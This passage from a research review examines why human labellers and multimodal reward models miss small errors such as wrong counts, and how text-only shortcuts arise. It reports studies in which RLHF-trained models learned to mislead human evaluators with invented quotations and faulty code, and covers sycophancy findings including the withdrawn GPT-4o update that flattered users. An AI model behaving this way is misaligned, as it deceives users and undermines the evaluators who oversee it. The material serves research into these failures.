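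After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose to 65% and 70% on the reading task, for the two reward models the researchers tried, and to 48% on the programming task. The models' accuracy hardly changed. The readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers worked slightly longer than before. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and made more consistent arguments, and its faulty programs more often passed the simple tests that people wrote.

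The rise after training is less certain than the figures from before training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, describes what they consider major bugs in the code. According to the post, the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the story. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only get better at sounding correct.

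They fixed these faults and some smaller ones in one of the three settings, and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, training barely improved accuracy, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so it's not entirely clear which change removed that pattern. They didn't repeat the study with people, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

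The 41% and 47% are still reasonable evidence about people, who had the passage in front of them, but the increase is weak evidence about RLHF as developers normally run it. The increase might be a fair model of one failure, in which the reward model scores a response without access to what the response is about.

### What preference data rewards

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the pairwise choices on which reward models usually train, which neither of those two studies examined. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and used GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to the user's own beliefs. A logistic regression on those features predicted the human choice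 in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreeing with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response won. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. But other things being equal, no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

A 56% win rate corresponds to a margin of 0.24, which is smaller than the 0.41 assumed for the bicycles. Labellers would produce this rate if they noticed 12% of differences in truthfulness and otherwise chose at random. The 12% shouldn't be taken too literally, because GPT-4's labels contain mistakes and many differences in truthfulness are trivial. Labellers would also produce 56% if they noticed every inaccuracy but usually cared more about something else.

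To test people's judgement more directly, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers then saw two replies, one explaining why the user was wrong and one agreeing persuasively, and chose the better one. Five people judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They couldn't look anything up. They also weren't the users who held the belief, so flattery shouldn't have affected them much. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

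The test was severe because the researchers had told a model to deceive people subtly and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, also did not do well on it. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false reply above the full explanation 45% of the time. When the truthful reply was only a short denial, such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false reply higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. As with the bicycles, the correct text was the shorter one.

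### Three causes of a missed error

When a labeller picks the description that wrongly lists four bicycles, they may not have checked the number, may have checked but been unable to tell whether it was right, or may have seen the mistake and preferred the description anyway. The label is the same in all three cases, but the remedies are different.

People neglect some errors because they don't look for them. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings from people who had just checked for errors followed the errors more closely than ratings from people who hadn't. Asking labellers to check before they choose should help a bit, and it adds little expense beyond their time.

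More effort won't help a labeller who can't tell which response is right. The crowdworkers judging misconceptions had no reference to consult, and some of them could not have worked out whether the claim was true however hard they tried. In a photograph, a third bicycle may show only as a few pixels of handlebar behind two others. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), a set of image descriptions with errors marked by people, annotators could answer "unknown" when, for instance, an object was too small to recognise. Stricter instructions would probably just make labellers guess more confidently, but a sharper image or a known count would fix the problem.

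Other labellers see the error and don't mind it. Someone who wants a caption for a holiday album may know that there were three bicycles and still prefer the description with the quiet street in it. The label correctly records a real preference. Better-trained labellers would make the same choice unless the developer asked them a different question.

Something like this contributed to OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update went out on 25 April 2025, and the company began rolling it back three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes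 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

The small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' judgement. There is no reason to think those users misread anything. They approved of what they saw, at least at the time, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode is indirect evidence about small errors because a thumbs-up is a reaction to a single response, flattery is very different from a miscount, and OpenAI's account doesn't specify how much each change contributed.

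A fairly simple experiment could separate the three causes. Participants would choose a description, count the bicycles, and choose again. Those who count four couldn't tell, those who count three and change their minds hadn't looked, and those who count three and keep their choice have a preference. Hosking, Wen and Sharma and their colleagues didn't do this, and none of them used images, so their results can't tell us how often people notice a wrong count or colour. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) describe a related gap in research on sycophancy, which does not evaluate how people perceive the responses.

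### When people do catch details

People can do much better than these figures suggest. The 84.1% preference for minimally edited summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work implies that people noticed the improvement 68% of the time, if they otherwise chose at random. That is above the 40% needed in the bicycle example, but the difference was easy to find because the two texts were almost identical. Even in the harder conditions that Sharma and colleagues studied, truthfulness increased a response's chance of being preferred.

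People may also care about small visual errors more than the bicycle example suggests. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PerceptionRubrics* that miscounts and reversed positions stand out to users, and that people prefer descriptions that capture more of the important details. They compare such errors to a wrong digit in a table of financial figures, which makes the table a failure however good the rest is. That seems right for a financial table. In a description of a street scene, how much an error matters depends on why the person wanted the description, and a labeller working through generic preference data usually doesn't know that.

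Checking one claim at a time should be easier than comparing two whole descriptions, and researchers who need reliable image labels tend to work this way. Annotators for HalDec-Bench judged single sentences against the picture, with continuous quality checks and a later review of their labels. Saito and colleagues replaced annotators who fell short, which suggests that a narrow question isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues also gave crowdworkers narrow questions, but the crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers did. Part of the difficulty may be that those questions covered a whole text, so crowdworkers had to find a suspicious claim before checking it, whereas a question like "Are there four bicycles?" already identifies the claim to check.

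### From labels to a trained model

Even a perfect measurement of labellers' habits wouldn't be enough to predict what a model learns from them. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-*n* sampling from an earlier model, with *n* up to 32, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often as *n* grew. But this behaviour became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. The starting models and prompts differed, so the comparison can't show why the results diverged. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

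More recent work suggests that at least one kind of sycophancy comes from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families. They found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every version that had been trained further. Post-training includes imitation as well as preference optimisation, so this result alone doesn't show that preference labels are the cause.

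The clearest comparison in these studies changes only the reward. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model instructed to deceive, then used a reward to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply selected by the Claude 2 reward model endorsed the falsehood about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an idealised reward that always preferred a truthful reply if there was one. Many of the failures therefore came from the scoring, since the samples in those cases included a truthful reply.

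The reward model also improved when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation it was scoring. So it could already distinguish some true replies from false ones, but gave the difference too little weight by default. To judge a reply about the number of bicycles, the model would also have to count them correctly in the photograph, which it may fail to do even if the labeller counts carefully.

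## Reward models that score image answers without using the image

A reward model that receives an image may still score responses without using it. It is trained to predict which of two responses was preferred, and if their wording is enough to predict that, it doesn't have to check details in the image, such as the number of bicycles. A *text-only shortcut* is a pattern in the wording that predicts the preferred response without the image. A simple example is that the longer response is usually preferred.

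One way to look for shortcuts is to remove the images and measure how much accuracy falls. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Devil Is in the Details* for reward models trained on three datasets, and accuracy fell very little.

### Removing the image

They built the reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on a single dataset with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the image encoder fixed.

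The largest dataset, VLFeedback, has about 80,000 requests with four responses each, labeled by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. POVID has about 17,000 requests. It uses standard answers as the winning responses and inserts false details into them to produce the losing ones. RLHF-V has about 5,700 requests, and people made its winning responses by correcting the errors in a model's answers.

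Li and colleagues held back 1,000 requests from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the others for testing, and made sure that no image appeared in both training and test data. They then removed the images during training, during testing, or both. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the winning response higher.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
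|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Without any images, accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points. On RLHF-V the difference was 1.5 points, or six pairs out of 400, which could easily be due to chance. On POVID the difference was two pairs.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a fairer measure is how much of its accuracy above 50% a reward model keeps without the images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies this correction to a similar test of policies. Reward models trained with images but tested without them kept 88% of their above-chance accuracy on VLFeedback, 98% on POVID and 93% on RLHF-V.

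When two answers differ only in saying "three" or "four", a model without the photograph should do little better than guess which one is preferred. Suppose the wording of each pair either reveals the preferred answer completely or leaves the model to guess. An accuracy of 85.5% then means that the wording reveals the preferred answer in 71% of RLHF-V's pairs. The real clues are surely less clear-cut, but a reward model could guess on every pair whose answers differ only in a count and still have a respectable average accuracy.

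### Testing on other datasets

A model that never received an image reached 85.5% accuracy on RLHF-V, so the wording of the response pairs must contain enough clues to identify the preferred response that often. This doesn't mean that a model trained with images relies on the same clues. It might compare each response with the image, since the image and the wording point to the same response in most of these test pairs. Even if a model trained with images does well without them, it may use the image when it has one and rely on the wording only when it doesn't.

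Testing on a different dataset helps to separate these possibilities. Checking a claim against a picture works the same way wherever the pair came from, whereas a clue in the wording depends on how somebody put the dataset together. So Li and colleagues tested each reward model, with images, on all three datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
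| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset each was trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID got every POVID test pair right but did no better than chance on RLHF-V. The losing responses in both datasets contain claims that the image contradicts, so a model that had learned to check claims against images should have done much better on RLHF-V.

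The drop could have other causes. Li and colleagues assume that all three datasets share the goal of faithful and helpful responses, but GPT-4V and a person correcting errors may apply that goal differently. The amount of training data made little difference. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback requests averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on all 79,000.

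To tie the drop to shortcuts specifically, they defined a measure called *shortcut-failure degradation*. For each training dataset, they trained a second reward model without images, from the same starting weights. They used this text-only model to split the test pairs from another dataset into those it got right and those it got wrong. Shortcut-failure degradation is the difference in the standard model's accuracy between the two groups:

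$$\mathrm{SFD} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{standard model} \mid \text{text-only model right}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{standard model} \mid \text{text-only model wrong})$$

The standard model had the picture in both groups, and if its judgements were unrelated to the text-only model's, the difference in its accuracy between the groups would be about zero. Across the six combinations of training and test dataset, the difference ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. A 39.5-point gap could mean, for example, 84% accuracy where the wording learned in training points to the right response and 44.5% where it points to the wrong one.

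I would expect some gap even without shortcuts, because some pairs are hard or mislabelled, and two models with the same starting weights tend to fail on the same pairs.

But Li and colleagues raised accuracy on other datasets by ten points by changing the training, which would have done little if those pairs were simply too hard.

### Where the shortcuts come from

Length is the easiest clue to measure. The winning response is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A preference for longer text therefore helps on RLHF-V and hurts on POVID, which may partly explain the poor transfer between them.

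Length can't be the main clue, though. A rule based only on length would get at most about 69% of pairs right on POVID, 60% on VLFeedback and 68% on RLHF-V, far below what the text-only models achieved. When Li and colleagues removed pairs from each test set until the preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to be longer, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

POVID found a more specific clue. Inserting a false detail into a standard answer often adds description that the user never asked for. A reward model can learn that unrequested description marks the losing response, whether or not the description is true.

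For example, a user might ask what colour the dog is in the photograph of the bicycles, where the standard answer is "The dog is brown." Somebody then makes a losing response by changing this to "The dog is brown and has a red ball beside it." There is no ball, so the label is correct. But after thousands of similar pairs, a model can predict the label from the extra clause without using the image. A model that relies on this shortcut would prefer the wrong answer "The dog is black" to "The dog is brown and is lying to the left of three bicycles", which is entirely true but has an extra clause.

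Li and colleagues ran a similar test by slightly modifying the two responses in a POVID pair. Both the standard model and the text-only model then failed to score the correct response higher. This is one hand-made example, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts in the data more readily than they learn to use the image, because a pattern in a short text is easier to learn than the fine detail in an image. The Bradley-Terry loss can make this worse. Each pair changes the model's scores with a strength proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's current lead. This factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal but about 0.05 once the wording has given the winner a lead of 3, so only about a tenth of the pair's original influence remains for learning about the image.

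Encoding images in more detail helped only partly. InternVL2 can divide an image into pieces and encode each one separately, and Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces. Raising the limit made no real difference to accuracy on the dataset a model had trained on. It did improve accuracy on other datasets, except for the model trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well. But going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced shortcut-failure degradation. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

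The image encoder stayed fixed, so training could change only how the rest of the model used its output. A reward model that also trains its encoder might learn more from the images, but it could still use the same easy clues.

### Giving more weight to pairs where the shortcut fails

It would be difficult to remove every clue from a dataset, since many are too subtle for people to notice. Li and colleagues instead use a text-only model to find the pairs for which the wording isn't enough. They train it alongside the main reward model on the same pairs, without the images. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss, the pair gets the weight

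$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}$$

in the main model's training. Suppose the text-only model gives the true winner a 20% chance and the main model gives it 80%. The losses are 1.61 and 0.22, so the weight is 0.88. If the text-only model is already 95% sure of the true winner and the main model only 60% sure, the losses are 0.05 and 0.51, and the weight falls to 0.09. The main model has plenty left to learn about that second pair, but most of what it would learn is probably the shortcut.

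The researchers also interpret the weight in terms of information. If the image removes a share $\rho$ of the uncertainty that remains after reading the text, the weight for well-trained models is roughly $1/(2-\rho)$. This is one half when the image removes none of that uncertainty and one when it removes all of it. After training, they discard the text-only model, so scoring a response takes no more computation than before.

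Average accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, halving the gap to about 12 points. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions gained less, 6.4 and 6.8 points. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations.

The method also made the reward models more useful for choosing responses. Li and colleagues used them for best-of-64 sampling from InternVL2-8B and had GPT-4o grade the selected responses. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of mixed visual skills. Selection by the standard RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, whereas selection with the new weights raised it to 44.5.

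Results were better on MMHal-V, a version of a hallucination benchmark in which the grader also receives the image. Selecting responses with the standard reward models raised the score from 3.26 to 3.70 (VLFeedback), 3.43 (POVID) and 3.55 (RLHF-V), and the new weights raised these scores further, to 3.74, 3.71 and 3.61. So even the standard reward models, which rely heavily on wording, can pick out more faithful responses. They may use the image to some extent, or some of the wording clues may help by themselves, since models probably get certain kinds of claim wrong more often than others.

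The largest improvement was for POVID, which is a little surprising because if the wording alone identifies the better answer in nearly every pair, there are hardly any pairs left to emphasise. Perhaps the text-only model takes time to learn the clues, and the main model benefits from the image in the meantime, but the published results don't show whether this is the reason.

### Evidence from human preferences

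Of the three datasets, only RLHF-V has labels from people, and it contains corrections instead of overall preferences. Its wording might reveal which answer in a pair is preferred, because human-edited text reads differently from a model's own. The test therefore hasn't covered generic preference data labelled by people, which matters most for judging whether ordinary comparisons teach a reward model to notice a fourth bicycle.

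*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists RLHF-V and three larger sets, MM-RLHF, WildVision and VisionArena, as having preferences that people mostly supplied or verified. Published image-removal tests on the three larger sets are hard to find, though somebody may have run one.

Reward models may learn shortcuts from preference data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT2IT-MRM* that the winning responses in MM-RLHF often come from stronger models, so a reward model could learn to recognise those models' style. VisionArena users put a question about an image to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 30,000 of these conversations, with extra terms for style features such as length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.27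 over all requests and 0.46 for requests that only asked for a description of the image, the highest of any category. These coefficients apply to a normalised difference in length, so they aren't directly comparable with the margin of 0.85 in the bicycle example.

This confirms that the wording of a response helps predict human votes, most of all for descriptions. It doesn't show how well wording alone would predict them, or how much the image would add. The votes seem reasonably sound. When neither side called a tie, users agreed with expert annotators 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77%.

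The subject of a request doesn't reliably show whether a reward model needs the image. Chen and colleagues had machine judges tag each of some 414,000 pairs from seven datasets with the three most relevant skills, and counting was among them in about 11% of pairs. But if the response with the right count also tends to be longer or better formatted, a reward model can predict the label without counting.

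Researchers can also test what the images contribute by training a reward model on text preferences alone and evaluating it on image tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *BaseReward*, starting from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Multimodal RewardBench, a broad test of reward models, four versions trained on text-only datasets scored between 68% and 71%, while three trained on multimodal datasets scored between 62% and 70%. Preferences about images did not improve overall accuracy on this benchmark, partly because the text data had more material on safety and mathematics.

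The results were very different on the hallucination questions in another benchmark, VL-RewardBench, where the versions trained on text preferences scored 57.6–62.6% and those trained on multimodal preferences scored 78.4–95.5%. So the models do learn something relevant to visual errors from multimodal pairs. It could be how to check a claim against the picture, or what false claims tend to sound like. The highest-scoring version was trained on MMPR. Yu and colleagues explain in their survey that a model produced losing responses for this dataset by continuing an answer without access to the image, and text written that way may well have a recognisable style. All of these tests included the images, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

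The clearest evidence that a model does use the image comes from a judge, a general model prompted to compare two responses. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, with no extra training, using the correct images, images from other questions or a blank grey square. Its accuracy fell towards chance with the wrong images or the blank square. The judge had not trained on preference pairs like the benchmark's, so it had no opportunity to learn which wording tends to win there.

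The comparison with Li and colleagues' reward models is loose, however. Half of the test was image-editing tasks, in which the responses are themselves images, so a grey square hides what the judge is scoring. The other half involved reasoning about images, and there the judge was right only 55.1% of the time with the correct images, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

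## Tests of reward models and judges on small visual errors

Removing the picture shows how much a reward model depends on it, but not which errors the model misses when it has the picture. Benchmarks for reward models are better suited to finding those errors. Each benchmark is a set of preference pairs with carefully checked labels, and a model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better response.

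### How the choice of pairs shapes the score

In *VL-RewardBench* (2024), Li, Wei and colleagues collected 1,250 pairs and used them to test 16 vision-language models as judges. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who removed the images.) Of the pairs, 749 concern hallucination, 318 concern reasoning and 183 are general requests.

The judges seemed much worse at perception than at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini chose wrongly in 67.9% of the "existence" pairs, where the error is about whether an object is in the picture. Qwen2-VL-7B chose wrongly in 80.9% of the "recognition" pairs, which cover misread text, positions, scenes and faces. The average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck.

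That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two kinds of pair were chosen differently. The general and hallucination pairs came from existing preference datasets. Four small models judged each pair three times, and a pair was kept only if all four got it wrong in most of their attempts, which left 3,785. People then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, leaving 932. The reasoning pairs were not filtered by the small models. Commercial models wrote their answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them.

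Eleven of the 16 judges did worse than random guessing on the hallucination pairs, choosing the wrong response more than half the time. None did worse than guessing on the reasoning pairs. This is what one would expect if the filter keeps pairs in which something about the worse response leads small models to prefer it. Qwen2-VL-7B was also one of the four models in the filter, so its high error rate is largely a result of how the pairs were selected.

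The table gives accuracy in per cent. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, and macro-average accuracy is the mean of the three category scores.

| Judge | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |

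The gap between hallucination and reasoning nearly disappears for GPT-4o and reverses for Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro. On a random sample of pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models got more than 95% right.

That 95% is not clear evidence that they check images, either. On three of the source datasets, reward models without images got 85–99% of pairs right using text-only shortcuts. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which supplying the image raised judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%. A random sample may therefore be easy because of its wording, while a filtered sample is deliberately hard.

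VL-RewardBench also provides little evidence about counting, since only 60 of its pairs have a wrong count as the error. Qwen2-VL's error rate on these pairs was 74.1% with 7 billion parameters and 55.9% with 72 billion.

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking a majority vote made little difference. GPT-4o's macro-average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but Qwen2-VL-72B's fell by 1.7 points between one vote and five. As with human labels, repetition averages out random mistakes but not a consistent preference for the wrong response.

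A larger benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), gives a different ranking of difficulties. It contains 5,211 triplets, each consisting of a request with an image, a better response and a worse one. The researchers paid experts to label the long responses and didn't select pairs on which small judges failed. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% overall accuracy. Most judges had particular trouble with reasoning and safety. Whether perception appears to be the weak point therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers choose the pairs.

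About 1,200 of these triplets pair a correct short answer to a visual question with a wrong option or number. For the bicycles, the pair would be "3" and "4". The wording provides almost no clue to which answer is correct, so this is a fairly clean test of perception. But it is easier than judging a description, because the judge knows from the question what to count, whereas in a long description the number is one claim among many.

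People still outperform the strongest model on the successor benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, scoring over 90% compared with 75–80%, according to Khanbayov and Kurban. The benchmark includes image editing, so the gap isn't limited to errors in text.

### Reference answers inside preference data

Scores on VL-RewardBench have risen substantially since 2024, and much of the progress came from training models specifically to judge. Li and colleagues found that such training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 14.7 points. In the original tests, Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 67.2%. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 83.5% for DT2IT-MRM, a reward model built on Qwen3-VL-8B, which cut the error rate in half, from 32.8% to 16.5%.

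The researchers trained it on 929,000 preference pairs. To make new pairs about single images, they started with requests that had reference answers and had one model write several responses to each. Using a single model keeps the style of the better and worse responses similar, which removes one common shortcut. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then scored the responses on six criteria, including accuracy, with the reference answer in its prompt. It scored them once side by side and once separately, and the researchers kept a pair only if the same response scored higher both times.

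When all the responses to a request scored badly, another model wrote a better one, again with access to the reference answer. When all of them scored well, the original model wrote worse ones from a distorted copy of the image.

The reference answer matters because a labelling model that can't answer a question is a poor judge of other models' answers to it, a criticism Zhang and colleagues make of earlier datasets. If GPT-5.2 miscounts the bicycles, it can still mark "four" as wrong when its prompt includes the correct answer, three. The resulting labels look like ordinary preference data, since each pair has a winner and a loser and the reward model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss. But some of the information in the labels is ground truth, the same kind that a verifiable reward would use directly, so the whole improvement shouldn't be credited to comparisons of overall quality.

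Some of the improvement may also be specific to this benchmark. The training data includes cleaned-up versions of VLFeedback, POVID, RLAIF-V and WildVision, four of the datasets from which VL-RewardBench took its pairs. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but not patterns of wording that run through a whole dataset, such as POVID's inserted details. But they also report a gain of about nine points over the previous best result on Multimodal RewardBench, which has different sources, so the reward model must have learned something more general too.

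### Changing only the visual claims

A benchmark score doesn't show why a judge chose the wrong response. The judge may have misread the picture, or read it correctly and given the error no weight. Labellers' choices are ambiguous in the same way. Asking for a count as well as a choice would help show which happened.

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses and changed only their visual claims, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. A judge model then scored the original and altered versions. If the altered version scored at least as high, they asked the judge a direct question about the image. A wrong answer meant the judge had misperceived the image, and a right answer meant it could perceive the detail but hadn't penalised the false claim.

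| Judge | Misperceived | Perceived but did not penalise | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

The first judge is a general model, and the second was trained to judge on text-only examples. In more than half of its errors, each judge had already answered the direct question correctly. Better visual perception alone would therefore not fix these judges. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model scoring a whole response can miss a detail it is able to report.

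The split is less exact than it appears in the table. A judge can answer the direct question correctly by luck, and the question points to a detail that the judge might not otherwise examine. A correct answer shows at most that the judge can extract the detail when asked, not that it did so while scoring. Park and colleagues also count ties as errors, although a judge that gives both versions eight out of ten has only failed to penalise the false claim, not preferred it.

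In the bicycle example, people had to prefer the correct count 70% of the time at equal length to offset their preference for longer text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy is almost the same, at 69.5%. If this judge labelled the pairs instead of people and had the same preference for longer text, it would choose the short, correct description and the long, wrong one about equally often. The comparison is loose because the errors here are different and breaking ties at random would raise the judge's accuracy somewhat.

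In a second comparison, the researchers introduced errors into the reasoning as well as the visual claims. Untrained judges then picked the correct response more than 80% of the time, over ten percentage points more often than when only the visual claims were wrong. A judge can reject faulty reasoning from the text alone, so one that does well on responses with several faults may still miss a wrong count in an otherwise sensible answer.

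### What training on altered responses changed

The third judge in the table is Flex-Judge-VL-7B after further training by Park and colleagues. They built about 3,000 training examples from MMPR, a preference dataset. For each example, they checked that the preferred response matched the known answer, then had a model write two worse versions, one with false visual claims and one with both false visual claims and faulty reasoning.

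The judge had to rank all three. It earned a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly wrong orders and 0 for the reverse order. The researchers trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Because they had added the errors themselves, they knew the right order and could compute the reward with a fixed rule, which in effect made it a verifiable reward.

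After training, the judge's error rate on the visual-claims test fell from 23.5% to 14.3%, which means it still missed about one altered response in seven. Failures to penalise fell by nearly half and misperceptions by a bit under a third. Training a judge to apply what it perceives should help most with failures to penalise, so the larger drop there fits.

It is less clear that the altered responses caused the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same judge with the same pairwise reward on 10,000 examples, either ordinary MMPR pairs or the new ones. On a broad benchmark, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.454 with the ordinary pairs and to 0.458 with the new pairs. On the three other measures, the new pairs were better by only 0.002 or 0.003. Rewarding the full ranking of three responses, instead of one pair at a time,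 raised the correlation more, to 0.476.

Agreement with people on a broad benchmark is a crude measure of how well a model catches small visual errors, because most of the comparisons don't depend on one. The new pairs might help much more with such errors than with overall agreement. The ordinary pairs were also a strong baseline, since the rejected responses in MMPR that a model wrote without the image probably contain many perceptual errors.

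Each altered response had to end in a wrong final answer, so a judge trained on the altered responses could learn to work out the answer and compare it with the last line, without checking the claims along the way. That works for a question like "How many bicycles are there?" but not for a description, which has no final answer.

### Changing the image instead

Researchers can also keep the response fixed and edit the image. Suppose a response claims that there are four bicycles in a photograph that shows three. Adding a fourth bicycle to the photograph makes the claim true, so a judge that uses the image should change its verdict. If it doesn't, this suggests that it ignores the image.

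Khanbayov and Kurban argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the edit may not have changed the judge's reading, their term for whatever value the judge extracts from the picture and uses in its verdict. If the reading stays the same, so does the verdict, just as it would if the judge never used the picture. They call this the perceptibility confound.

To address this, the researchers also test the judge on the original photograph. The judge scores a correct response and a copy with one false visual claim, and the detection rate is how often the correct one scores strictly higher. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can't beat 50%, and ties lower its score further. A detection rate above 50% is therefore evidence that the judge uses the image, even if it does badly on edited pictures.

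Under some assumptions, the two measurements also reveal how often the edit failed to register. Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the judge reads "three" in the original photograph, and $\pi_2$ the probability that it reads "four" in the edited one. Let $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ be how often its verdict changes when the researchers merely save the image again without changing its content. Then

$$\text{detection}=\pi_1,\qquad \text{edit score}=\pi_2-\Delta_{\text{null}},$$

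$$\text{detection}-\text{edit score}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)+\Delta_{\text{null}}$$

The first equation holds if the picture affects the verdict only by determining whether the judge's reading matches the claim, and if the judge has no other reason to favour either text. The judge then scores the correct response higher exactly when it reads "three". The second equation also requires that the judge never misreads the original photograph as "four". Its verdict on the false claim then changes exactly when it reads "four" after the edit. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves the edits the judge missed, plus its general instability.

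The last assumption fits counting poorly, because the most natural mistake is to be off by one. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that the assumption fails for attributes with only two possible values, as in two of their four datasets.

They tested nine judges on questions about charts, visual illusions, figures and maps. The larger two datasets had about 100 examples each, and the others only 16 and 22. These are some of the averages over all four:

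| Judge | Detection on the original image | Edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 |

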